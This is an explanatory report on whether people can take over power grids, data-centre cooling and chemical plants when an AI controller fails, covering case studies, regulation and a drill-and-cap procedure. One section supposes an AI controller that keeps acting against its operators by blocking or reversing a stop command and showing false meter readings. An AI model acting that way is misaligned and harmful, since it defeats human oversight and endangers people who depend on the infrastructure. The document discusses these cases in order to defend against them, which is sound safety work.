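- Managers refuse to allow a live drill because it is too dangerous. If the utility can't run one site by hand on a quiet Tuesday with the automation ready to switch back on, it should not count on running thirty during an attack.

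## Whether people can take over a system that AI has been running

The airline pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had all flown by hand before they used an autopilot, and the autopilot flew the same routes. An AI controller learns from data or simulated practice instead of following rules that an engineer wrote, so it may run equipment in ways nobody on the staff has tried. New York's utility regulators have warned of a "growing dependency" on AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

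### The argument

An optimiser is a program that searches for the cheapest or most productive settings within given limits. The argument that people could not take over from one has four premises:

1. An optimiser uses up spare margin, because margin costs money.
2. It adjusts more variables at once than a person can follow.
3. It reaches operating states that the staff have never run.
4. While it works well, operators and local controls look unnecessary, so the owner stops paying for them.

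The conclusion is that when the AI stops, takeover time exceeds buffer time.

Using up margin shortens the buffer, and the conditions described in the other three premises lengthen the takeover. But the premises establish only the direction of these changes, not the size. If a waterworks' buffer shrinks from six hours to four while its takeover time grows from two hours to three, people can still take over in time.

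The argument also assumes that people are the only backup for the AI. If an ordinary automatic controller takes over within a second, the staff's reaction time hardly matters.

### Two lines and fifteen minutes

Suppose two parallel power lines feed a city. Each can carry 1,000 MW continuously, or 1,200 MW for 15 minutes before it overheats. If one line trips, its power shifts to the other at once. The grid operator then has to redispatch, which means raising the output of power stations inside the city and lowering it outside. This cuts the flow on the remaining line by 10 MW a minute. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) For delays of up to 15 minutes,

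highest safe total flow = 1,000 + 10 × (15 − minutes before redispatch begins)

The system can run at 1,150 MW in total and survive the loss of a line if an AI responds immediately, but only at 1,050 MW if it depends on people who need ten minutes to begin responding.

Suppose the AI is down when a line trips at 1,150 MW. The staff need 25 minutes to bring the remaining line within its limit, but they have only 15. They begin after ten minutes and have moved 50 MW by the fifteenth, so the line is still 100 MW over its limit. If it then sags into a tree or somebody has to switch it off, the city loses its whole supply.

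A dispatcher could still save the line by disconnecting 100 MW of customers at minute 15, then reconnecting them over the next ten minutes as redispatch continues. The customers would lose about 8 MWh in total. This works only if somebody has chosen which customers to disconnect and the switches work without the AI.

The AI's failure does not cause an outage by itself. With both lines in service, the system is exposed for 20 minutes, because the staff take ten minutes to begin and ten to reduce the flow to 1,050 MW. If the AI fails ten times a year and a line trips twice a year, and the two are unrelated, a trip falls inside that window about once in 1,300 years. If each failure goes unnoticed for a day, the figure is once in 18 years. Neither estimate holds if a storm can cut the AI's data link and bring down a line at the same time. The argument is strongest where the AI can fail without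 anyone noticing, or where the same event can disable both the AI and the equipment it protects.

This loss is rare, while the higher limit lets the grid operator bring in up to 2,400 megawatt-hours more cheap power every day. The operator therefore has a steady reason to run at 1,150 MW.

### Data-centre cooling

In 2016 Google gave its data-centre staff an AI that recommended cooling settings. The staff learned some new practices from it, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let a later version act directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it works. Every five minutes the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and discards those it has little confidence in. The local control system checks the chosen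 actions against its own limits before carrying them out.

Operators of Google's cooling system can exit AI control at any time, which returns the cooling to the on-site rules that ran it previously. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system switches to a neutral state automatically. Without the AI, Google therefore loses energy savings that averaged about 30 per cent, but nobody has to operate valves by hand.

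The evidence on margin counts against the argument, at least for 2018. Google deliberately kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings. It said it would widen the range as the technology matured, and may have done so since.

Some of the AI's methods surprised the operators. In winter, for example, it produced colder water than normal to reduce the energy used for cooling. An unfamiliar state can still be a robust one, and colder water gives staff more time to respond if the chillers stop. If a cooling loop holds 100 cubic metres of water and absorbs 10 MW of heat, the water warms by one degree about every 42 seconds without the chillers. Each degree colder therefore adds about 42 seconds, as long as the pumps keep running.

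### Chemical plants and refineries

The case that best fits the argument is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials extracts butadiene for synthetic rubber. Two valves control the level of the liquid in the column, which has to stay steady. The plant's ordinary control computers could not manage the valves, so operators adjusted them by hand. An AI from the control-system maker Yokogawa learned the job on a simulator, then suggested settings that operators typed in, and finally moved the valves itself. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the AI ran the column for 35 days in early 2022, and that ENEOS formally adopted it after almost a year of operation.

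Operators can stop the AI, and separate safety equipment protects the plant. In Yokogawa's interview *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff said that if things went wrong they could "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation". The distributed control system (DCS), the plant's ordinary control computers, never managed the two valves, so going back presumably means that operators work them by hand again. An ENEOS manager gave the retirement of experienced staff as one reason to welcome the AI. The fallback thus depends on a skill that the plant is losing and that running the AI gives operators no reason to practise.

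Operators had run this column by hand for years, although one of the staff also said that a person cannot operate two valves at the same time. The AI uses 40 per cent less steam than they did, so returning to hand control would take about two thirds more steam than the plant uses now. A plant that had since given up its spare boiler capacity could not supply it.

During the 35-day trial, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had a way to stop it but weren't sure they had permission, and each call would have delayed a real takeover by minutes. They have since grown comfortable with the AI, and staff say they learn from watching it. These accounts come from the vendor and its customer, so they probably leave out some difficulties.

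AI also controls part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes several AI agents that run the unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas. In early results, the unit used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and needed far fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa connected the agents to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still apply. The article does not explain how operators would run the unit if the agents stopped. If the saving comes from circulating less amine, a sudden rise in acidic gas would use up the amine's spare capacity sooner.

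At the Big West refinery in the United States, an AI optimiser from Imubit adjusts a column that separates butane from heavier liquids. The two main controls are reboiler heat and a temperature at the top of the column, according to the *Q3 2025 Issue* of PTQ, a refining trade magazine. Senior operators checked the model's predictions before it took control. A person can follow two controls, so the concern that AI coordinates too many controls for people to take over hardly applies there.

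Other refineries use AI only to advise operators. TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, has tested a Honeywell system on its coker, a unit that breaks down heavy oil with heat. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* describes how the system predicts steam disturbances and has guided operators through alarms since January 2026. If it stops, operators lose the warnings but still have the controls.

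Honeywell's newer product, Experion Cognition, goes further, with agents that make some decisions on the operator's behalf. Honeywell (2026) announced it in June after a trial at Borouge's petrochemical site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. The company promotes it partly by saying that it can widen each operator's responsibilities and let less experienced people run a plant with a veteran's knowledge, the same staffing effects that worry critics. Energy Connects' *Borouge completes AI proof of concept in Ruwais* presents the trial as a step towards a control room that AI runs at full scale.

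Suppose such a system lets one operator cover two units that used to have one operator each, and that steadying a unit by hand takes 20 minutes. If the AI stops and disturbs both units, the operator has to steady them one at a time, so the takeover time for the second doubles to 40 minutes. In Honeywell's pilots, the platform predicted incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarms. That adds to the buffer while the AI works, but the operator loses those minutes when it fails.

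### Grid dispatch

On transmission grids, AI is mostly used to advise staff. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning that gives control-room staff real-time insights and recommendations. The staff make the decisions, and without the AI they would fall back on their usual tools. Utilities also use AI to forecast demand and decide what to maintain first, according to Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026). *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, from the US research organisation RAND, reports that grid operators have begun using AI to isolate faults, which is closer to direct control.

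AI may get more authority over the low-voltage networks that supply streets and homes. The German utility Stadtwerk am See worked with research institutes on AI controllers that could cut back solar generation to prevent congestion. In NS Energy's *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability*, Jan Etzel, the utility's head of grid operation, says power flows have become too multidimensional for people to oversee, "let alone control". The project simulated grid control with data from an industrial estate, so it doesn't yet show what happens when such a controller fails on a live network.

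Operators have little manual skill to lose on local electricity networks, because the cables normally have enough spare capacity to run unattended. The danger would come if a utility relied on the AI to prevent congestion and connected more solar panels and car chargers than the cables could carry without the AI.

Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory similarly says that, across the whole grid, uncertainty about demand, generation and weather creates billions of plausible scenarios, of which operators analyse only a few. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that the US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects in July 2026, several of them for running grids. A dispatcher who relied on a tool that checked millions of scenarios could not repeat its work by hand, but dispatchers today manage with a handful by keeping a larger margin.

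RAND's simulations offer some evidence about how people cope with unfamiliar states. Researchers simulated a grid thousands of times, giving AI to more and more of its operators. Performance held up until a critical mass had AI, then began to decline. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and the others struggled to understand these actions and respond. The operators without AI had trouble even though it was still working, and they worked for different organisations from the operators who had it. RAND's account includes no comparable test on a real grid.

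In a separate RAND study, researchers modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe and found that AI control of heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves. The extra reserve exists only while the AI runs. If the AI failed everywhere on the coldest evening, the buildings would draw their usual power again and the grid would lose more than half its reserve.

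| Deployment | What the AI does | Who can overrule it | What takes over if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google cooling, as of 2018 | Changes settings directly | Operators; local controls also check every action | Automatic on-site rules |
| Yokkaichi column | Moves two valves | Operators | Ordinary control computers, probably with valves worked by hand |
| Fadhili gas unit | Controls the core process | Existing safety functions; operators' role not published | Not published |
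| Big West column | Adjusts two main controls | Not published | Not published |
| Borouge trial | Recommends, and makes some decisions | Not published | Not published |
| Port Arthur coker | Predicts and advises | Operators make the decisions | Operators, without the warnings |
| Texas grid | Advises | Operators make the decisions | Operators, with their usual tools |

### Why optimised systems can be fragile

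Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that systems designed for high performance become robust to the uncertainties their designers considered, but hypersensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances.

Their theory's standard example is a forest with firebreaks. In a simplified version, a forester has 100 km of firebreaks to divide between two woods, and nine fires in ten start in wood A. The area a fire burns, in hectares, is 5,000 divided by the kilometres of firebreak in its wood.

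| Firebreaks in A and B | Average fire, sparks as expected | Average fire, nine in ten sparks in B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km and 50 km | 100 hectares | 100 hectares |
| 75 km and 25 km | 80 hectares | 187 hectares |
| 60 km and 40 km | 88 hectares | 121 hectares |

Putting 75 km in wood A gives the smallest average loss if the sparks fall as expected. If the pattern reverses, this split does nearly twice as badly as an even split. The forester calculated correctly, but the calculation left out the change that caused the loss.

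A system run by an AI controller may withstand other disturbances but not the failure of the controller itself. The review *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) gives the biological parallel of an organism that can withstand large changes in its environment but dies easily if something attacks the mechanism that regulates it.

Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and colleagues offer another explanation for large blackouts, in work cited by *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics* (2020). Growing demand uses up a grid's spare capacity until a blackout prompts engineers to reinforce the grid. This cycle keeps the grid near a critical point, where a small failure can spread widely, although nobody designed it to operate there. If they are right, grids run short of spare capacity even without AI. AI could make this worse by preventing the small blackouts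 that would have prompted reinforcement, so that demand had grown further by the time the AI failed.

Both theories are about the size of failures and don't estimate how long people would need to take over, so they support the margin premise more than the conclusion.

### Optimisers that came before AI

Refineries and grids used optimisers long before machine learning. Edison Tan of Imubit writes in PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) that advanced process control, which adjusts many settings together, became standard on every major refinery unit decades ago. Imubit sells a successor to this technology, but the history is not disputed. Grid operators have long used software to find the cheapest mix of generators that keeps power lines within their limits.

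In the two-line example, any automatic device that redispatched immediately would justify 1,150 MW, and its failure would leave the staff in the same position. The margin problem can therefore arise without AI.

Staff can usually find out more about what a conventional optimiser was doing than about what a learned controller was doing. Engineers can read a conventional optimiser's equations, rerun them on another computer and look up the limit it was working against. Staff who take over from a learned controller may have only the last settings. An expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". The contrast is not absolute, since a utility can log an AI's inputs and actions, and many operators could not explain their older software either.

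### Writing the margin into the program

An owner can also forbid the optimiser to use the margin. If the staff need ten minutes to begin, the owner caps the two lines at 1,050 MW, giving up 100 MW, however quickly the AI can act. Google's narrower operating range was a similar constraint. In the forest, a rule that no fire may burn more than 125 hectares leads to the split of 60 and 40 km. That rule gives up under half of the gain from optimising and removes most of the extra damage when the sparks move. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* argues more generally that a design that avoids total ruin is more robust than one that maximises average yield, even when the optimiser makes no errors.

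This addresses the margin premise well if somebody has measured the staff's delay. If a drill shows 13 minutes instead of 10, the cap should be 1,020 MW. Constraints cover only the dangers that somebody listed, and they don't help an operator who has forgotten how to redispatch.

The owner also has to keep the cap in place after years without trouble. The unused 100 MW looks more wasteful with each uneventful year, and the revenue it could earn is easier to measure than the benefit of avoiding an outage.

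### AI as an aid to restoration

AI might also shorten the takeover by helping people after a failure. In the opinion piece *Why generative AI is good for grids*, AI specialist Paul (2026) suggests that generative models could simulate thousands of ways to restore a microgrid (a small network that can run on its own) within minutes. The operator would then choose among the results. This is a forecast, and Paul proposes testing the idea on microgrids before wider use.

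The time saved depends on how much of a restart is spent making decisions. In the model restart with 80 blocks of load at ten minutes each, suppose dispatchers spend two of the ten minutes choosing the next block. An instant answer would save 2 hours 40 minutes out of more than 13 hours. The other eight minutes are spent on telephone calls and switching, which better plans don't shorten.

The tool would also need data on which breakers are closed. After a loss of SCADA, it would depend on the same telephoned readings as a paper map, and one wrong reading could spoil every plan it produced. It needs a computer, power and probably a network that the blackout or the attacker has not reached.

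Paul mentions that a model might find non-obvious switching sequences. These might save time, but a dispatcher would have to either check an unfamiliar sequence before sending a crew to carry it out or trust it unchecked. A safer use of the model is to run the simulations months earlier, let engineers examine the best plans, and print them for the substations. Dispatchers could then rehearse the plans and use them with the AI switched off.

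### When the AI is still acting

People can take over the controls when an AI stops, but the controls are not free if it keeps acting against its operators' wishes. This could happen because an intruder commands it, its goal was badly specified, or it is pursuing something its operators never intended. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that New York officials had such risks partly in mind in September 2026, after recent reports had raised the prospect of uncontrollable AI and attacks on key infrastructure. The crew probably cannot identify the cause in the first hour, but in each case its first task is to cut the AI off.

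In the two-line example, suppose a line trips and the AI adds 10 MW a minute to the other line instead of relieving it. The staff take five minutes to disconnect the AI, then need their usual ten minutes before they can act. When they start at minute 15, they have no buffer left and the line is carrying 50 MW more than it was just after the trip. To survive this, the two lines could carry no more than 950 MW in total before the trip, 200 MW less than with a working AI.

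The way people cut the AI off matters more than how quickly they do it. A stop button on a screen sends a request to software, and an AI with enough access to the control system might be able to block or reverse it. Google's AI ran in the cloud and sent its actions to each data centre, so unplugging the link would have stopped new commands. An AI that runs on the plant's own controllers has no such link, so the crew would need a local switch that physically disconnects its output.

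Staff also have to check the set points and the backup controller's program against a stored copy before they rely on the fallback, as they do after an intrusion.

The readings may also be false. If the AI supplies the dispatcher's display and shows 900 MW on a line carrying 1,150, the 15 minutes run out before anyone starts. No cap on the flow protects against that, so the line needs a meter and a relay that the AI can't reach, and a crew member who compares the meter with the screen.

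Operators may also hesitate because stopping the AI is itself risky. If they stop it while both lines are in service at 1,150 MW, then for the next 20 minutes losing one line would overload the other. The Yokkaichi operators asked permission before stopping an AI that was working properly. Operators who feared causing a blackout in a city would probably take longer to decide.

### Whether AI has lengthened an outage

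Published accounts of the blackouts in Ukraine, Chile, Spain and Portugal, the Colonial shutdown and the July 2026 water attacks attribute the delays to causes such as damaged equipment, dead batteries and missing staff. None of them describes an AI system in control, so none shows AI lengthening an outage. The argument's conclusion therefore rests on reasoning, simulations and trials in which the AI kept working.

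This is weak evidence that AI control is harmless, because few utilities have had to disclose where they use it. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year, starting within 60 days. Officials called it one of the first such efforts in the United States. In October, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, asked the state's regulator for a similar review, including how much human oversight each system has. Tong said that utilities there were certainly using AI but that the extent was not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

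An outage report normally records when the power failed, what broke and when the power came back. To show that AI had lengthened the outage, the utility would also need to have recorded when the AI stopped, what state it left the equipment in, and how long the staff took to work out that state.

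## Conditions to set before AI is given control

Before a utility lets an AI control anything, it can measure how long its staff would need to replace the AI. The procedure below uses that measurement to set how much control to allow. A utility can adopt the procedure voluntarily, or a regulator can make it a condition of approval.

1. Measure the takeover time in a drill that the shift does not expect.
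2. Estimate the buffer time for the states the AI will use, meaning the combinations of flows, levels and pressures it may choose.
3. Restrict the AI to states in which the takeover time is shorter than the buffer time, with a margin.
4. Install a cut-off that disconnects the AI and leaves the plant running.
5. Keep readings that the AI cannot alter, local controls, and enough people on every shift to use them.
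6. Repeat the drill after every major change to the AI, the equipment or the staff.

The main official guidance is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies from seven countries. It covers parts of steps 3 to 6 but includes no time limit for replacing the AI and no recommendation that operators measure how long replacement takes.

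### Timing the takeover

The first drills have to be run on a simulator, or during a trial in which the AI stays well inside the old limits. In the two-line example, the staff need ten minutes to begin redispatching after a line trips. The utility can test this safely on a mild night, when the lines carry 900 MW in total and either could carry all of it alone. An instructor disconnects the AI, hands the dispatcher a card with a mock report that one line has tripped, and measures the time until the first power station changes its output.

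Timing in a drill should start when the instructor disconnects the AI, since a real failure may not set off an alarm. In some simulator drills, the AI should keep running while its display shows a false flow reading. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses, and these drills would test whether staff do this.

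The utility should use its slowest drill result plus a margin, because a real takeover could be slower still. If conditions stay the same, the chance that the next takeover will be slower than all n previous drills is 1 ÷ (n + 1), or one in eleven after ten drills. Reducing that chance to one in a hundred would take 99 drills.

### Finding the shortest buffer

Engineers should calculate the buffer for the worst state the limits allow, after the worst failure the utility plans for. A log of the states the AI chose during its trial is not enough, because a learned controller may choose different ones later.

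In the earlier water example, a town's tower held 250 usable cubic metres and supplied 700 a day. An AI that pumps when electricity is cheapest might let the tower fall to 30 per cent each morning before refilling it. If the AI and the pumps then fail together, the 75 cubic metres left would last just over two and a half hours at average use, and under an hour and 20 minutes if morning use is double the average. A crew that needs three hours to start the pumps by hand would be too late, although the AI has never run the tower dry or set off an alarm. To give the crew three hours at double use, the tower has to stay at least 70 per cent full through the morning, before adding any margin. (All these figures are invented.)

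### Enforcing the limit

If staff took ten minutes in the drill, they could protect the two lines at up to 1,050 MW. Adding a 30 per cent margin raises the time to 13 minutes and lowers the limit to 1,020 MW. A separate device should reject any command that would exceed the limit, as Google's local cooling controls do, because a limit written only into the AI's program stops working if the program goes wrong.

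CISA and its partners tell operators to set thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI and returns to other systems, for example when the AI's performance falls too low. The utility also needs the limit on flow, because a performance threshold doesn't help if an AI that was performing well stops suddenly with flow at 1,150 MW.

### Cutting the AI off

Disconnecting the AI should not stop the plant. The owner has to choose whether each device then holds its last setting, moves to a stored safe one or passes to a backup controller. Holding the last setting is usually safe for a grid between faults, but it is unsafe if the AI was halfway through filling a tank, because the valve stays open.

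A backup controller can itself cause a jolt when it takes over. If it was idle while the AI moved a valve, it may send the valve back to the position it last commanded. Engineers avoid this by making the backup track the valve's actual position, and a drill should test that it does.

Anyone on shift should have written permission to use the cut-off without calling a manager. The agencies also advise owners to secure the right to disable AI features in their supplier contracts, and to ask whether a product works without a constant internet connection. This matters for operators preparing for isolation under CI Fortify, because an AI that runs on a supplier's computers would stop as soon as the operator disconnected, and might stay off for months.

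### Readings and staff

An independent reading needs a sensor, wire and display that the AI cannot write to. Somebody also has to check that the sensor measures the quantity shown on its label. The US control room regulation for liquid pipelines, in the eCFR, already requires operators to do this by comparing their SCADA displays with the field equipment, point by point, whenever they add or move equipment or make other changes that affect safety.

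The approval should cover only the shift size that passed the drill. If three dispatchers completed it in ten minutes, the time two would need is still unknown.

CISA and its partners recommend limiting how far an AI controls equipment without a human in the loop. They expect this oversight to keep people trained, but it will probably do so less well than they hope. A dispatcher who approves a change every five minutes approves 96 in an eight-hour shift, and after a few quiet weeks is unlikely to check each one closely. Approving a command also gives no practice in working out what the command should be. The agencies also warn that staff may lose manual skills if they rely heavily on AI.

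### When to repeat the drill

Retraining the AI, raising a limit, removing a panel and cutting a shift are all major changes. Retraining will cause the most argument because it can happen often. The agencies encourage operators to keep refining their models with new data, and if a supplier retrains the AI monthly, the utility would have to run twelve full drills a year.

A less burdensome rule is to replay old data through each new version on a test system. If the new version stays within the states already covered and the staff have not changed, the utility can continue to rely on its last drill result. Otherwise, it drills again before the new version takes control. The replay can miss behaviour that appears only in conditions missing from the old data, so the separate device that enforces the limit has to stay in place.

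### What the restriction costs

Running the two lines at 1,050 MW instead of 1,150 MW gives up 100 MW of cheaper power. If that power is $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than power from stations in the city, the cost is

100 MW × $20 × 8,760 hours = about $17.5 million a year

This assumes the lines would otherwise run full all year. If they would be full a third of the time, the cost is about $5.8 million.

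Each minute the staff need to take over requires another 10 MW, which costs $1.75 million a year, so the three-minute margin costs $5.3 million a year. Training that made the takeover one minute faster would save about 40 times the $40,000 cost of the drill programme described earlier.

To compare the cost with that of the outage, suppose each undelivered megawatt-hour costs customers $10,000 (an invented figure). Losing 1,150 MW for six hours would then cost them $69 million.

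| Situation | How often a line trips while the AI is out of action | Average outage cost a year without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice each AI failure at once | Once in 1,300 years | About $50,000 |
| Each AI failure goes unnoticed for a day | Once in 18 years | About $3.8 million |

On these figures, the cap costs far more than it saves. It would pay for itself only if the AI were out of action during about one in eight line trips, which is plausible only if the same event causes both. An attacker could disable the AI and then open a line. Against such attacks alone, the cap would be worth its cost if they happened more than once every four years, or more than once every 16 years if the blackout lasted a full day.

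The calculation leaves out deaths and damaged equipment. The city's residents would also suffer the outage, while the cheaper power may go to the grid operator or its customers elsewhere. A regulator could therefore reasonably demand a cap that the owner would not choose.

The operator could get most of the benefit at lower cost. Applying the cap only during storm warnings and security alerts would cost $600,000 a year, at 300 hours a year. A timer that sounds an alarm whenever the AI stops sending a regular signal would turn most unnoticed failures into noticed ones, which is worth up to $3.7 million a year in this example. It would not catch an AI that keeps sending the signal while doing the wrong thing.

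### People or a simple controller

The largest saving would come from not relying on people in the first few minutes. A basic automatic controller that began redispatch within one minute would let the lines carry 1,140 MW, reducing the cost of the restriction from $17.5 million to $1.75 million a year. A relay that disconnected customers until the remaining line was within its limit would deprive them of about 8 megawatt-hours each time it acted, at a cost of roughly $80,000.

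A simple, separate controller is a useful fallback because it works at any hour, does not need practice, and follows rules that engineers can read and test. Google's cooling system falls back to this kind of controller.

The argument for relying on people is that a simple controller handles only the events its designer expected, which is why load shedding could not stop the grid collapse in Spain and Portugal. Idle equipment can also fail unnoticed, as Transelec's backup power did in Chile. A person can walk to a meter, find that it is broken and try something else.

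| Failure | People | Simple separate controller |
|---|---|---|
| The process runs away in seconds | Too slow | Copes if designed for it |
| Many sites fail at once | Calls queue up | Each site's controller acts alone |
| A sensor gives a false reading | May notice, but slowly | Usually acts on the false reading |
| Somebody has changed the plant since the last review | Can adapt if they know about the change | Acts on old settings |
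| An event nobody foresaw | Can improvise if the process is slow | May do nothing, or make it worse |
| The AI is off for weeks | Tired, and probably too few | Copes, with less efficiency |
| An intruder is in the control network | Can use local controls | Fails if it shares the network or the software |

CISA and its partners ask for a way to revert from AI control to "traditional automation or manual". In most plants it is sensible to use both, with the conventional controller keeping the plant stable for the first minutes or hours until people take over. Staff then have to be able to take over before the controller can no longer keep it stable.

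Using both means staff rarely take over, so they lose the ability sooner. Some drills should therefore switch off the backup controller as well as the AI. If the lines ran at 1,140 MW and the AI and its backup failed together, the remaining line would still be 90 MW over its limit after 15 minutes. The relay that disconnects customers covers that case, provided it has its own sensors and shares no network with the AI or its backup.

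The harder disagreement is over plants where no simple controller works. The Yokkaichi column, for example, has a fallback only while its operators remember how to work the valves by hand. The AI should not take a process into a state that neither people nor a simple controller can hold, unless the plant can shut down safely from that state.

### What is binding

None of the guidance on AI in operational technology is binding. CISA and its partners describe their principles as voluntary. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions, and suggest that operators ask whether an established technology would do the job before buying an AI system.

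The binding rule closest to a limit on takeover time applies to grid control centres. Under NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, standard EOP-008-2, an operator that loses its main control centre must have its backup fully working within two hours. It must also have written procedures that cover the transition and state who decides to switch. The standard is enforceable because FERC has approved it. FERC's notice *Approvals of Reliability Standards* shows that the previous version already required a yearly test.

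That standard covers the loss of a control centre, though, so a utility whose screens all work when its AI stops may never have to use it. Two hours would also be far too long for the two lines, which allow 15 minutes at most. According to a post on the industry site Energy Central, almost all of NERC's cybersecurity standards predate generative AI and neither allow nor forbid it.

In 2026, grid regulators dealt with computing mostly as a customer. NERC published a voluntary guideline on large loads in May, and in July FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to write standards for connecting large computing loads. The law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), reports that NERC has seen such customers cut their demand or make it fluctuate within seconds, leaving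 operators little or no time to respond. A utility that supplies a large data centre should therefore include the centre's sudden disconnection among the failures in step 2.

For liquid pipelines, the yearly test of the communication plan is binding with or without AI.

Nuclear regulators have mostly relied on their existing rules. The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and concluded in October 2024 that they could generally accommodate AI. According to NEI Magazine, the gaps it found include safety-related software, training and human factors, which directly affect whether operators could take over. In a joint paper, the US, British and Canadian regulators recommend continuous monitoring, but adoption is voluntary. They call the pace of AI development "somewhat antithetical to the slow and methodical change process" of the nuclear industry, according to MeriTalk.

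In March, the NRC (2026) also issued Part 53, a new licensing route for reactors that is binding on plants that use it. *Navigating Nuclear* (K&L Gates, 2026) explains that Part 53, unlike the older operating rules, lets a reactor change its output automatically in response to outside signals, under certain conditions. Such a signal could come from an AI that balances the grid. Applicants can also use analysis to justify how many licensed operators they will have, and the NRC could ask them to include a timed manual takeover in that analysis.

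Montana came closest to legally requiring a tested way to return to human control. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". It would also have required them to test a fallback plan and review it every year. Legislators later removed the requirement to be able to disable the AI, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The section now in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the owner writes after deploying the AI. A plan the owner prepared under federal requirements satisfies this requirement.

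Voluntary guidance can still affect how a company is judged after an outage. Crowell & Moring expect CISA's CI Fortify programme to raise the standard that regulators, insurers and courts look for, and the AI principles could have the same effect in court.

### How the procedure fails in practice

Nobody seems to have published results from a procedure like this, so its possible failures have to be inferred from the incentives.

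The regulator should choose when drills happen, for example by telephoning the control room at any time within a three-month window. If the staff know the date, the best dispatcher could swap onto the shift and they might start in six minutes instead of ten. The limit would then rise to 1,090 MW, which is worth $7 million a year to the owner. But if the AI and a line failed on an ordinary night, the remaining line would still be 40 MW over its own limit when the 15 minutes ran out. Announced drills are the easiest to arrange and are still useful as training, but they shouldn't be used to set the limit.

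Staff cuts tend to come after approval, once the AI has worked well for a year or two. One desk staffed around the clock takes about five people, and removing it might save $750,000 a year. If the remaining dispatcher needs 15 minutes to begin, the safe limit falls from 1,050 to 1,000 MW, which costs $8.8 million a year. Owners will keep the desk only if removing it forces them to lower the limit. The approval should therefore require the limit to drop automatically whenever a shift is short-staffed, including when someone calls in sick.

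The limit is the hardest condition to protect. Each 10 MW increase is worth $1.75 million a year, and no single increase causes a visible problem. If a line trip coincides with an AI outage only once in decades, a limit that is far too high can look safe for someone's whole career. A regulator could allow an increase only after a new unannounced drill. It could also cut the limit to 1,000 MW if six months pass without a successful drill, and keep it there until the staff pass one.

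During a cold spell the operator may have good reason to ask for more flow for a few days. The regulator could agree if the operator puts extra dispatchers on every shift and sets an end date in advance. The device that enforces the limit should automatically return to the old value on that date.
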